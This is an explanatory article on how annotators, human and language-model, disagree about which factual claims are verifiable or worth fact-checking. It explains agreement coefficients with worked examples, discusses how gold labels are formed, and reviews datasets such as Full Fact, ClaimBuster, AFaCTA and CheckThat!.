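# Annotator disagreement about which factual claims matter

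## What are annotators asked, and how is their agreement measured?

Fact-checking organisations, misinformation researchers and companies that build AI models depend on annotators, people who label texts according to written instructions. Language models now do some of the same work. A common task is to pick out the factual claims in a political speech, a batch of social media posts or an AI model's answer, and say which of them deserve a check. Annotators often disagree about this, sometimes because one of them made a mistake, and sometimes because careful people can read the instructions differently or have different views about what is worth knowing. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what the annotators had to decide and what an agreement score measures.

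### Three questions about one passage

Here is an invented paragraph from a local news site:

> It rained in Leeds on Tuesday. The city's hospitals cancelled 1,200 operations last winter. The health minister is a disgrace. By next spring the waiting list will have doubled.

An annotator may face up to three questions about each sentence.

| Sentence | Is it a claim? | Can anyone verify it? | Does it matter? |
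|---|---|---|---|
| It rained in Leeds on Tuesday. | Yes | Yes, from weather records | Not to most readers |
| The city's hospitals cancelled 1,200 operations last winter. | Yes | Yes, if the hospitals publish their figures | Probably |
| The health minister is a disgrace. | No, it is an opinion | – | – |
| By next spring the waiting list will have doubled. | Yes, about the future | Not until spring | Probably |

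A claim is a statement that something is the case. A verifiable claim is one that available evidence could show to be true or false. Researchers often treat the two as one question. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, defined a claim during the 2015 general election as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". Full Fact's fact-checkers ruled out "I woke up at 7am today" because, although it describes the world, no public record could settle it. The instructions in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, likewise require a factual statement that evidence could refute before applying any other criterion.

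Predictions are hard to label. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, told annotators of pandemic tweets to count a verifiable prediction as a verifiable claim. An annotator following that instruction still has to decide whether the waiting-list sentence is verifiable now or only once spring arrives.

A check-worthy claim is a verifiable claim that someone judges worth a fact-checker's time. A widely used annotation scheme comes from ClaimBuster, a claim-spotting system whose developers worked with US presidential debates. The scheme has three labels, which *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) applies to hate speech: check-worthy factual statement, unimportant factual statement, and non-factual statement. Under this scheme, the cancelled operations are check-worthy, the rain is unimportant, and the remark about the minister is non-factual. *Machine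 Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses the term more broadly, describing check-worthiness detection as finding any checkable assertion about the world, with no mention of importance. An agreement score for "check-worthiness" may therefore measure only whether annotators agree on which claims are verifiable.

Even where importance is part of the definition, it can mean several things. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) has separate annotator questions on public interest, harm to society and the need for a professional fact-checker. It gives "The sky is blue" as an example of a claim that interests nobody and so needs no check. The answers to these questions often differed in the pilot data of Alam and colleagues. Of 305 English tweets that contained a verifiable claim, the final labels marked 241 as interesting to the public, 160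 as needing a professional fact-checker and 125 as harmful to some person, company, product or society at large. A "no" on the fact-checker question did not always mean that a claim was unimportant. In 64 cases the label was "too trivial to check", which the instructions reserve for claims that deserve a check but could be settled by an amateur with Wikipedia.

Some instructions combine these ideas. In *MultiCW*, a multilingual dataset, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) treat a claim as check-worthy if it meets any of four criteria: significance for policy, health or safety; controversy; impact on opinion or behaviour; or an influential source. They also list four grounds for exclusion, including triviality and common knowledge, any one of which is generally enough to exclude a claim. A president's remark about yesterday's rain seems to meet a condition on each list. They acknowledge that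 check-worthiness is a continuum, which they divide into yes and no for practical reasons. Two annotators could rank a hundred claims in the same order and still disagree on many labels because one sets a higher threshold.

Importance can also mean how central a claim is to a question. If someone asks an AI model why Tuesday's cricket match in Leeds did not go ahead, the rain becomes the most important fact in the passage and the cancelled operations are irrelevant. Claim importance in this broad sense is how much a claim matters for a stated purpose, and evaluators of AI answers use it to define "nuggets", the pieces of information that a good answer should contain. An annotator told only to "mark the important claims" has to decide on the purpose herself.

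The purposes behind the labels differ as well. Fact-checkers need to rank claims because they cannot check everything. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted about 160 fact-checking organisations worldwide in 2018. Full Fact and its peers use detection tools to find candidates and then choose among them, so their published fact-checks do not cover a random sample of public claims, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out. Researchers also need labels to train the detection tools. Full Fact's volunteers labelled sentences from political television, and a model trained on those labels highlighted claims in live transcripts for the charity's staff.

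In AI evaluation, the labels are a standard for comparison. For *WildClaims* (2025), two of the researchers labelled factual claims from conversations with AI assistants as check-worthy or not, partly to test how well automatic methods could do the same. Anyone who scores an answer for accuracy faces a similar choice about how much each error matters, since a simple count treats a wrong date in an aside and a wrong dose of medicine equally. Developers also train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and these judgements usually reflect a view about which errors are serious.

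### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that guesswork produces agreement too. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, calculate that two people who choose between two labels at random, each label half the time, will agree on half the items. With three equally likely labels they will agree on a third. The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

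kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The fraction divides the agreement annotators reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two annotators read 100 sentences and mark the check-worthy ones. Each marks 10, and they have 5 in common.

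| | B marks it | B leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A leaves it | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 sentences, so raw agreement is 90%. If each had marked a tenth of the sentences at random, both would mark a given sentence 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

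The 90% looks good mainly because check-worthy sentences are rare. Of the 90 agreements, 85 concern sentences that neither annotator wanted, and on the sentences that somebody did want the two do much worse: A picked ten, and B picked only half of them. Kappa comes close to this overlap when a label is rare. Artstein and Poesio derive a formula for the case where both annotators mark equally often. If d is the share of items that both mark, and e the share that only A marks (and likewise only B), then

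kappa = d / (d + e) − e / (1 − (d + e))

With d and e both at 0.05, that is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. The subtracted term shrinks as the label gets rarer, leaving the chance that a claim flagged by one annotator is also flagged by the other, which is roughly what an editor would want to know.

Correcting for chance does not make agreement scores from different datasets comparable. If two annotators each mislabel 5% of sentences, independently of one another, their raw agreement is 90.5% regardless of how many sentences are truly check-worthy. But their kappa is about 0.81 if half the sentences are check-worthy and about 0.61 if only a tenth are. Real datasets differ at least this much in that share. In the test sets that *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) drew from existing work, it ranges from 6% in ClaimBuster to 50% in a set of sentences from COVID-19 news.

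Several coefficients share the logic of kappa and differ in how they estimate chance and what data they accept:

- Cohen's kappa, the one in the worked example, is for exactly two annotators and uses each one's own label frequencies.
- Fleiss' kappa takes any number of annotators and counts agreeing pairs. If two out of three people mark a claim, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores a third. Expected agreement comes from everyone's labels pooled together, and different people may label different items, as the guide *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) explains.
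- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also pools the labels, tolerates gaps in the data, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale of public interest, "probably" against "definitely" can count for less than "definitely not" against "definitely".

For the 100 sentences above, Fleiss' kappa is again 0.44 and alpha is 0.45. Artstein and Poesio found that the choice between individual and pooled frequencies seldom makes much difference in practice, and that the difference shrinks with more annotators.

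Agreement scores depend heavily on how chance agreement is defined. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, compare kappa-like scores with two alternatives that some researchers prefer when labels are rare. PABAK fixes expected agreement at one half, while Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p) for yes/no labels, where p is the share of "yes". The worked example scores 0.80 on PABAK and 0.88 on AC1, compared with a kappa of 0.44. However, two annotators who each marked a tenth of the sentences at random would still average 0.64 on PABAK and 0.78 on AC1. Menzner and Leidner don't say which coefficient is best, but they advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results and to report raw agreement and label frequencies beside it.

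Published agreement scores are often hard to compare. Of the five datasets that Majer and Šnajder used, two report a version of kappa, two report a Krippendorff coefficient, and ClaimBuster reports no agreement score. Annotators also judged different things across the five, such as whether the public would be interested in a claim from a debate, or whether a company's environmental claim was explicit enough. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable and only make sense in relation to the task.

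Many papers translate the number into a word, usually following the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch described these bands as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper, according to the medical review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (2023). On a stricter scale by McHugh, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* (2024) sets out for clinical laboratories, 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". Krippendorff's rule of thumb for content analysis set 0.8 as the standard and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. So the two annotators with a kappa of 0.44 agree moderately, weakly or too little for even tentative conclusions, depending on the field.

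A high agreement score would not show that the annotators were right, either. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, annotators from one newsroom might agree closely about which claims matter but disagree with most of the newsroom's readers.

### From several answers to one gold label

Most training and testing methods require a single answer per item, called the gold label, which later users of the data treat as correct. Majority vote is the most common way to choose it. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues collected labels from 80 volunteers, up to five per sentence, using seven categories that they then reduced to claim or no claim. They kept a sentence if at least three people had labelled it and more than half of them agreed, which left 4,777 of 6,304 sentences. The other quarter had too few labels or no majority answer. A model trained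 or tested on such a dataset encounters fewer hard cases than it will in use.

Majority voting also hides how close the vote was. A claim that three of five annotators find check-worthy gets the same gold label as one on which all five agree, though the narrow result depends partly on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a claim check-worthy, a random panel of five will still vote against it about 32% of the time. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) add that a majority can outvote the few real experts on a hard item and can hide the view of a minority group. A soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer, would keep this information.

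Adjudication replaces the vote with a discussion. In the pilot by Alam and colleagues, two to five annotators first labelled each batch of 25 to 50 tweets independently. They then met to settle their differences, and took any that remained to a meeting of all the authors. When a dispute exposed a gap in the guidelines, the team rewrote them and revisited its earlier labels for that question. Discussion catches slips and vague wording that a vote does not. But it also produces consensus by persuasion, and much of that may come from the most senior or most stubborn person. Labels from after the discussion can't be used to measure agreement, because Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, require annotators to work independently.

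Researchers can also select annotations that match their own. According to Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, ClaimBuster's team did this to make sure that everyone shared the same assumptions. Its gold labels for "important" therefore lean towards what the team already considered important.

Dawid and Skene introduced a more statistical approach in 1979. Their method assumes that each item has one true but hidden label, estimates how often each annotator errs from the pattern of answers, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Xu and Jurgens observe that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguity in the item. These models will therefore treat an annotator who consistently cares about claims that the others ignore as unreliable, and give her labels less weight. That is sensible if she has misunderstood what a verifiable claim is, but if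 she has a different view of what matters, the item may not have a single true label.

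## Do annotators agree on which claims can be verified?

Whether evidence could settle a statement seems to depend less on personal taste than whether the statement matters. Full Fact's annotation scheme is based on this idea. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left importance out of their definition of a claim because they considered it subjective, dependent on context and best left to fact-checkers. Importance also changes over time. For example, claims about the EU became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum.

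### The Full Fact study

In an early version of the scheme, volunteers accepted or rejected each sentence as a claim. That version also described several types of claim, including trivial ones, but Full Fact dropped these types because they still required political judgement. One annotator could consider "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial, while another could consider it a claim about the law. In the final version, annotators choose a category for each sentence, on the theory that this takes more thought than voting "claim" or "not a claim" and leaves less room for bias.

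The charity found its 80 volunteers through its newsletter. They gave 28,100 annotations to the 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of four British political television programmes. For context, they saw the two sentences before each one. The researchers tried a narrow and a broad way of turning the seven categories into a yes/no label.

| Category | Example | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
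| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | Claim | Claim |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | Not a claim | Claim |
| Current laws or rules | British rules allow fewer children per carer than other European countries do | Not a claim | Claim |
| Prediction | School funding "will have fallen by 5% by 2019" | Left out | Claim |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | Left out | Not a claim |
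| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | Not a claim | Not a claim |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | Not a claim | Not a claim |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 across the seven categories, 0.70 for the narrow version and 0.53 for the broad one, which the researchers adopted.

The most common disagreement was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", which accounted for 668 of the 1,718 disagreements in the researchers' tally (39%). Both yes/no versions put these two categories on the same side, so this disagreement doesn't lower either agreement score (0.70 or 0.53). Of the remaining disagreements, 189 cross the line between claim and non-claim in the narrow version and 752 in the broad one.

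The fact-checkers accepted the lower score because they cared about recall, the share of real claims that a detection tool finds. A tool trained on the narrow labels would skip the tetanus sentence because it contains no quantity. For someone monitoring a live debate, missing a claim like that is probably worse than reading a few unnecessary highlights.

The decision to count "other type of claim" as a non-claim was partly editorial. The category covers voting records, quotations and statements about opinion polls. Anyone could verify many of these, but Full Fact seldom writes about them. The 0.53 therefore measures agreement about the kinds of claim the charity usually checks. The researchers had removed importance from their definition of a claim, but grouping the labels this way partly restored it. If they had counted the category as a claim, 1,065 disagreements would have been between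 a claim label and a non-claim label, instead of 752. Alpha might not have fallen in proportion, because it also depends on how common each label is.

### Hard cases at the boundary

Later annotation projects often made different rules for the same kinds of difficult sentence. Full Fact, for example, counts predictions as claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) told its annotators to reject speculation such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) accepted a US governor's promise to "fix the darn roads", because a pledge to improve at least some roads is specific enough to check.

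Whether a claim about personal experience counts as verifiable depends on who is speaking. Full Fact excludes "I can't save for a deposit" because no public information could confirm it. But when the governor of Alaska thanked his wife in a speech, Ni and colleagues counted the sentence as factual because it gave her name and said they had been married for 34 years.

One of Full Fact's volunteers asked how to label a speaker's rhetorical question about why unelected officials in Brussels should make rules about the size of banana bunches. The charity said to label such a question as the claim it implies. The annotator still has to decide whether the implied claim is that the rule exists, that the officials are unelected, or both.

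Vague quantities make it hard to decide whether a claim can be verified. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) treat a statement that the Japanese government spends "a large budget" on scholarships as impossible to verify, but accept the same statement with a figure in yen. Ni and colleagues describe a gradual scale, on which "Birmingham is small" is an opinion, "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is more verifiable, and a comparison of the two populations is clearly verifiable. Their annotators could answer "maybe" for cases like the middle one, but then had to say whether the claim leaned towards fact or opinion.

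The line between fact and opinion is the hardest to draw, because one sentence can contain both. Some earlier datasets excluded every opinion, but Ni and colleagues object that adding "I believe" to the false claim "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" doesn't make it less harmful. They count a sentence as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also contains opinion. For example, when a governor mentions "needed" work to widen a motorway, the roadworks are a fact even though the need for them is a matter of opinion.

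This rule doesn't help when the same words can express either a fact or a feeling. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" may be praise or a statement about rankings. Ni and colleagues call it verifiable because rankings exist. In another example, a governor describes a COVID-19 vaccination plan as an outrageous breach of federal law. Ni and colleagues lean towards calling this unverifiable because the governor named no legal provision, although courts do decide whether plans break the law. Another annotator could reasonably reverse both decisions.

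### AFaCTA and language models as annotators

Ni and colleagues wanted to separate verifiability from check-worthiness completely, and found datasets that had mixed the two up. In data from CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, a verifiable tweet about the Italian prime minister's announcement of a national lockdown was labeled "not check-worthy". Another tweet, which accused Democrats and the media of using the virus to scare people, was labeled "check-worthy" even though no evidence could establish their intentions. Ni and colleagues count a statement as verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough specific information to start looking for evidence.

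Two doctoral students who knew the research on claim detection applied this test to 816 sentences from governors' speeches. Their kappa was 0.69 before they discussed their answers, and 0.58 on a separate set of 140 tweets about COVID-19. Most disagreements were over sentences that were partly specific and partly vague. The students settled them by debating whether a fact-checker would know where to look.

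The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, as an annotator. They set it three tasks for each sentence:

1. Say directly whether the sentence contains objective information.
2. Separate the facts from the opinions, then reason about whether the facts are verifiable.
3. Argue for and against the sentence being objective, then judge the debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time because models can favour whichever side comes first.

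Each task carried one vote, with the third vote split between the two judgements. On the 49% of sentences where every vote agreed, GPT-4 matched the final labels 98% of the time, compared with an average of 95% for the two experts. On the remaining sentences, GPT-4 matched 75% of the labels and the experts averaged 91%. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the final labels came from their own discussion.

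The experts agreed with each other less on sentences where the model's votes were split (kappa 0.63) than on the rest (0.74). The model's inconsistency is therefore a weak sign that people will also disagree. Asking GPT-4 the same direct question 11 times was a poorer guide. Even when all 11 answers agreed, they were right only 84% of the time, which suggests that a model can repeat a mistake unless something makes it consider the sentence differently.

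### Claims in AI answers

AI answers mix facts with advice, caveats and general remarks, so anyone who evaluates them must first decide which parts are verifiable. Microsoft researchers Metropolitansky and Larson asked three people, one of them an author of the study, to do this for 6,490 sentences from 396 answers by the company's Copilot assistant. The annotators practised on two sets of nine answers, discussing their differences after each set. Two of them then labelled each remaining answer independently.

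Alpha was 0.44 on the first nine answers, 0.54 on the next nine and 0.72 on the rest. The practice samples were small, but a rise this large suggests that much of the early disagreement arose because annotators read the instructions differently. The annotators may also have learned to imitate the author, whose view prevailed in the final disputes.

Some disagreement remained after practice. The annotators also recorded their confidence, and alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of final-round sentences where both felt sure. If claims were about as common in the remaining 18% as in the rest, the annotators must have disagreed on roughly four in ten of those sentences, not much better than the five in ten expected from coin tosses.

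Instructions matter just as much when the annotator is a model. Metropolitansky and Larson ran six methods on the same sentences with the same model, GPT-4o, so only the prompts and procedures differed. The share of sentences in which a method found a claim ranged from 40% for VeriScore to 99% for SAFE, whose prompts contain no instructions for sentences without a claim. Human annotators found claims in about 63% of the sentences.

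*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports a high kappa of 0.77 among three raters, who compared two lists of claims from the same text and chose the one with less unverifiable content. The raters did not have to decide whether any individual claim could be verified, so the kappa does not measure agreement on that question. The choice between lists was usually easy because one list came from SAFE, which extracted statements as subjective as "I am 1000% better".

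Agreement was much lower when Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked about individual claims. They took 958 statements from AI-written paragraphs on scientific topics and had two people with a degree in the relevant field judge whether each was "scientifically check-worthy". Kappa was 0.29 overall, ranging from 0.17 in the arts and humanities to 0.43 in the physical sciences and mathematics. Raw agreement was 77%.

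The disputes the researchers describe are about verifiability, despite the label's name. The annotators agreed that "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" qualified. They split on "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. They also split on a claim that climate migration can lead to conflict, which one annotator found too vague and the other took to cover conflict of any kind. VeriScore's extraction model had filtered out much of the unverifiable text, so the annotators saw fewer of the easy cases that would have raised their agreement score.

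A dataset's rules for combining labels can hide this sort of disagreement. In the Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, a model revised each claim to make it verifiable, and three professional annotators then judged it. They could label it "unevaluable" if nobody could verify it even in principle. The researchers generally kept that label only when all three annotators chose it, and otherwise ignored it. If two annotators considered a claim unverifiable and the third found evidence for it, the published label is "supported". Even under this rule, 9.1% of the 1,913 claims were labeled unevaluable.

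Annotators disagree further when they try to check such claims. The experts in *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, reached an alpha of only 0.39 on whether claims were accurate. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence is needed to support a claim about what "most states" say about the UN Security Council. In *VeriTrail* (2025), which tested whether AI-written claims followed from their source documents, alpha was 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator had reported being unsure. The researchers reviewed the disputed claims and found that some labels were mistakes and others were reasonable readings of the claim or the evidence.

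Annotators agree more when ambiguous cases are removed. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of false claims by language models, raised human kappa from 0.80 to 0.92 by filtering out samples with ambiguous claims. A tool that scores well on the filtered data has been tested on few of the claims that people disagree about.

### Disagreement about what counts as one claim

Most of these studies gave annotators a ready-made list of sentences or claims, but people split the same text into claims in different ways. "The city's hospitals cancelled 1,200 operations last winter" could be one claim, or it could be two: that the hospitals cancelled operations last winter, and that there were 1,200 of them. Kappa for the later labels doesn't include disagreement about how to split the text.

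Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, studied this stage with German administrative documents. Two people independently split three documents into atomic facts, and seven language models did the same for 800. To compare two lists, the researchers paired each fact with the one closest in meaning in the other list, discarded weak matches and measured the overlap. Agreement between people, between models, and between people and models still varied widely after the researchers had revised their guidelines several times.

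The annotators differed most over how finely to split sentences that contain "and" or "if". In one of the researchers' examples, a dog "was brown and very tall", which could be one fact or two. The annotators also differed over whether to repeat context. If a benefit is available only to residents under 25, each fact about the benefit could restate that condition or leave it out. Restating it makes each fact longer but lets readers understand it without the others.

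Schmidt and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign that the guidelines are incomplete. This is plausible for conditions, since a rule could require annotators always to repeat them. But the evidence is limited to three documents and two people, and several revisions of the guidelines would also be likely to fail if there were no single correct way to split a text. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that there isn't one, using a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. The sentence divides naturally into one claim per state, but the concept of an atomic claim also allows an annotator to extract "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson decided not to score methods on atomicity.

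Guidelines can still give annotators a shared convention. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement when splitting health narratives into atomic claims. That figure is not corrected for chance, because there is no fixed list of items that an annotator could have left out.

How a text is split can also change whether a claim is verifiable and what evidence counts. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and mark it false. Song and colleagues don't break some statements into atomic claims, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment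 for serious misconduct. Splitting that statement would make each piece easier to check but lose what the precedent was.

### How much easier is verifiability?

Disputes about whether a claim can be verified are easier to settle than disputes about its importance, because annotators can look for the evidence. Clear rules and practice also seem to settle many disputes about verifiability. Some material causes little disagreement to begin with. In Alam and colleagues' study of COVID-19 tweets, annotators agreed closely on which tweets contained a verifiable claim.

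But leaving importance out is not enough to produce agreement. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, annotators had to consider both importance and verifiability when judging whether a claim was check-worthy, and their alpha was 0.57. Full Fact's volunteers, who were not asked about importance, reached 0.53, and the science graduates and other specialists who judged AI-written claims reached a kappa of 0.29. The texts, annotators and coefficients differ too much to rank the studies, but the results don't show that verifiability is reliably easier to agree on.

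Annotators agree much more easily on statements with names, dates and figures than on generalisations, comparisons without a standard, and opinions that contain a fact. In these harder cases, annotators have to decide how much detail is enough, and they may set different thresholds. Most of the disputes that researchers describe are about what a sentence means or how strictly to apply a rule, and few are about what the annotators care about. Better instructions could therefore resolve some of them, and a "too vague to say" label could record many of the rest.

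## Do annotators agree on which claims are worth checking?

Under ClaimBuster's definition, a factual sentence is check-worthy if the general public would be interested in knowing whether it is true. Annotators therefore had to predict the public's interest rather than report their own, and two of them could disagree simply because they had different ideas about what interests the public.

### How ClaimBuster got its labels

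Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, applied this definition to 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. They counted a claim that the country had lost 163,000 jobs in a month as check-worthy, and "I am a son of a Methodist minister" as unimportant. They also counted the remark that America is a nation of immigrants as unimportant, and used it as a training example, explaining that the public would not be interested in checking it, though plenty of people might disagree.

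The 405 paid annotators were mostly students. An earlier trial on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower had produced poor labels, according to Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*. Each annotator first labelled 40 training sentences and saw the correct answer after each one. After that, roughly one sentence in ten was a hidden test on which three experts had already agreed. The team gave each test answer a penalty and averaged them:

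- −0.2 for matching the experts
- 2.5 for confusing a check-worthy sentence with a non-factual one
- 0.7 for any other mistake

Annotators counted as "top-quality" if they had labelled at least 50 sentences and their average score was zero or less. Only 101 people qualified, and the dataset uses only their labels.

This filter is stricter on annotators who call too few claims check-worthy than on those who call too many. Of the hidden tests that the top-quality annotators saw, 17% were unimportant claims and 31% were check-worthy ones. With that mix, an annotator whose only mistake was to call every unimportant claim check-worthy would average 0.17 × 0.7 − 0.83 × 0.2 = −0.05 and pass, while one whose only mistake was to call every check-worthy claim unimportant would average 0.31 × 0.7 − 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.08 and fail. ClaimBuster's labels may therefore lean towards "check-worthy". Mistaking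 an unimportant claim for a check-worthy one was the most common type among the 511 errors that the top-quality annotators made on these tests.

Pay depended on the same score. For a sentence of average length, an annotator who never skipped one earned 10 cents with a perfect record and 3 cents at the cut-off. This encourages annotators to be careful, but also to guess what the experts would say.

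Arslan and colleagues stopped collecting labels for a sentence once at least two top-quality annotators had given it the same label and that label made up more than half of those collected. Over 99% of sentences reached this point, but the rule would give a similar result even if annotators disagreed often. If the first two annotators split between "unimportant" and "check-worthy", a third who chooses either label creates a majority of two to one.

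The number of labels each sentence needed is more informative. Two labels were enough for 64% of the sentences finally classed as non-factual, 52% of those classed as check-worthy and only 35% of those classed as unimportant factual claims. Annotators found it relatively easy to agree that a sentence contained no factual claim, but much harder to agree that a factual claim didn't matter.

One of the most troublesome sentences to label dates from 1960, when Richard Nixon complained about what John F. Kennedy had said of his stand on Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups off the Chinese coast. Annotators skipped it six times, and 14 of them labelled it before it was classed as check-worthy. It isn't clear whether "the general public" here means the voters of 1960 or people today. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, note that in the first round, annotators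 chose "check-worthy" more often for recent candidates than for earlier ones. They conclude that check-worthiness depends on time and context, and doubt that it is a suitable filter for detecting claims.

### What happens when researchers discard disputed sentences

ClaimBuster's final version discarded some annotators, along with 29% of the labels, but kept nearly all its sentences. Other datasets leave out sentences, including ClaimBuster's first training set, from 2015, which contained only the 1,571 sentences on which two top-quality annotators had agreed. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues describe a project with similar instructions that reduced 2,100 labelled sentences to 264 "high-quality" ones.

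Discarding the sentences that annotators disagree on makes a benchmark easier. Suppose annotators agree on 70 out of 100 sentences and split evenly on the other 30. A detection tool matches the gold label on 95% of the agreed sentences but only half of the disputed ones, because their labels are close to random. Its accuracy is 81.5% on the full set and 95% without the disputed sentences.

If ClaimBuster's developers had kept only the sentences that two labels settled, the mix of labels would also have changed, with unimportant claims falling from 11% of the dataset to 6%. A tool could then do well mostly by telling factual sentences from non-factual ones, so its score would be a poor measure of whether it can judge importance.

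### The CheckThat! competition

Entrants in CheckThat!'s check-worthiness task build software that predicts which parts of a debate, speech or tweet deserve a fact-check. The organisers compare the predictions with gold labels, whose source has changed several times.

In 2018 and 2019 the labels came from FactCheck.org, an American fact-checking site. A sentence was labelled check-worthy if the site had checked it and not check-worthy otherwise. Only 282 of the 8,946 sentences in the 2018 data, about 3%, were labelled check-worthy. Allein and Moens point out that FactCheck.org's staff first ask the speaker for evidence and publish nothing if the evidence is good enough. A claim can therefore be labelled not check-worthy even though a professional thought it was worth checking.

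The 2020 edition moved towards social media and used annotators who worked for the organisers. By 2022, the English data had grown to 3,040 tweets, according to *Leveraging Social Discourse to Measure Check-worthiness of Claims for Fact-checking* (Sundriyal, Akhtar and Chakraborty, 2023).

*Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness* (Alam, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2023) describes datasets that define "check-worthy" in different ways: English debate sentences from ClaimBuster, Arabic tweets with labels based on a set of questions about COVID-19, and Spanish tweets and transcripts that journalists with fact-checking experience labelled. The best F1 scores were 0.90 for the English debates, 0.81 for Arabic and 0.64 for Spanish. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are check-worthy.) These scores can't show which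 language is hardest, because the definitions, annotators and label frequencies all differed. About 10% of the Spanish test items were check-worthy, compared with 75% of the Arabic ones.

Another set consisted of English tweets with images. One expert and one new annotator labelled 736 of them for the final test, after discussing their differences on a trial run of 50. Their kappa was 0.49 and 38% of the tweets were check-worthy, so they must have disagreed on about one tweet in four. The expert then resolved the disagreements, so the gold labels for the disputed tweets are largely one person's opinion.

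If both annotators chose "check-worthy" equally often and the expert never changed her mind, the new annotator's F1 against the gold labels would be about 0.68. The competition's winning software scored 0.71, so it matched the expert roughly as well as a person who had practised with her. A score much closer to 1 would mainly show that the software had learned the expert's preferences.

### Seven questions about COVID-19 tweets

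Alam and colleagues' pilot study of pandemic tweets is useful because the same team asked annotators about verifiability, importance and harm separately. The team collected 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets from March 2020, each with at least 500 retweets. Annotators first saw only the text and decided whether it contained a verifiable claim. They then saw the tweet as it appeared on Twitter and answered the other questions, skipping questions 2 to 5 if they had found no such claim.

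| Question | The researchers' description | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim? | Objective | Over 0.9 |
| 2. Does it appear to contain false information? | Subjective | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 3. Will it affect or interest the general public? | Partly subjective | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | Partly subjective | 0.4 to 0.5 |
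| 5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | Subjective | 0.8 |
| 6. Is it harmful to society, and why? | Objective | About 0.5 |
| 7. Should a government body pay attention to it? | Subjective | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Questions 5 and 6 don't fit the idea that people agree about verifiability and disagree about importance, though most of the table does. Whether a fact-checker should spend time on a tweet is a judgement about importance, yet annotators agreed on it almost as well as on whether the tweet contained a claim. They agreed much less on a question about harm, even though the researchers considered that question objective.

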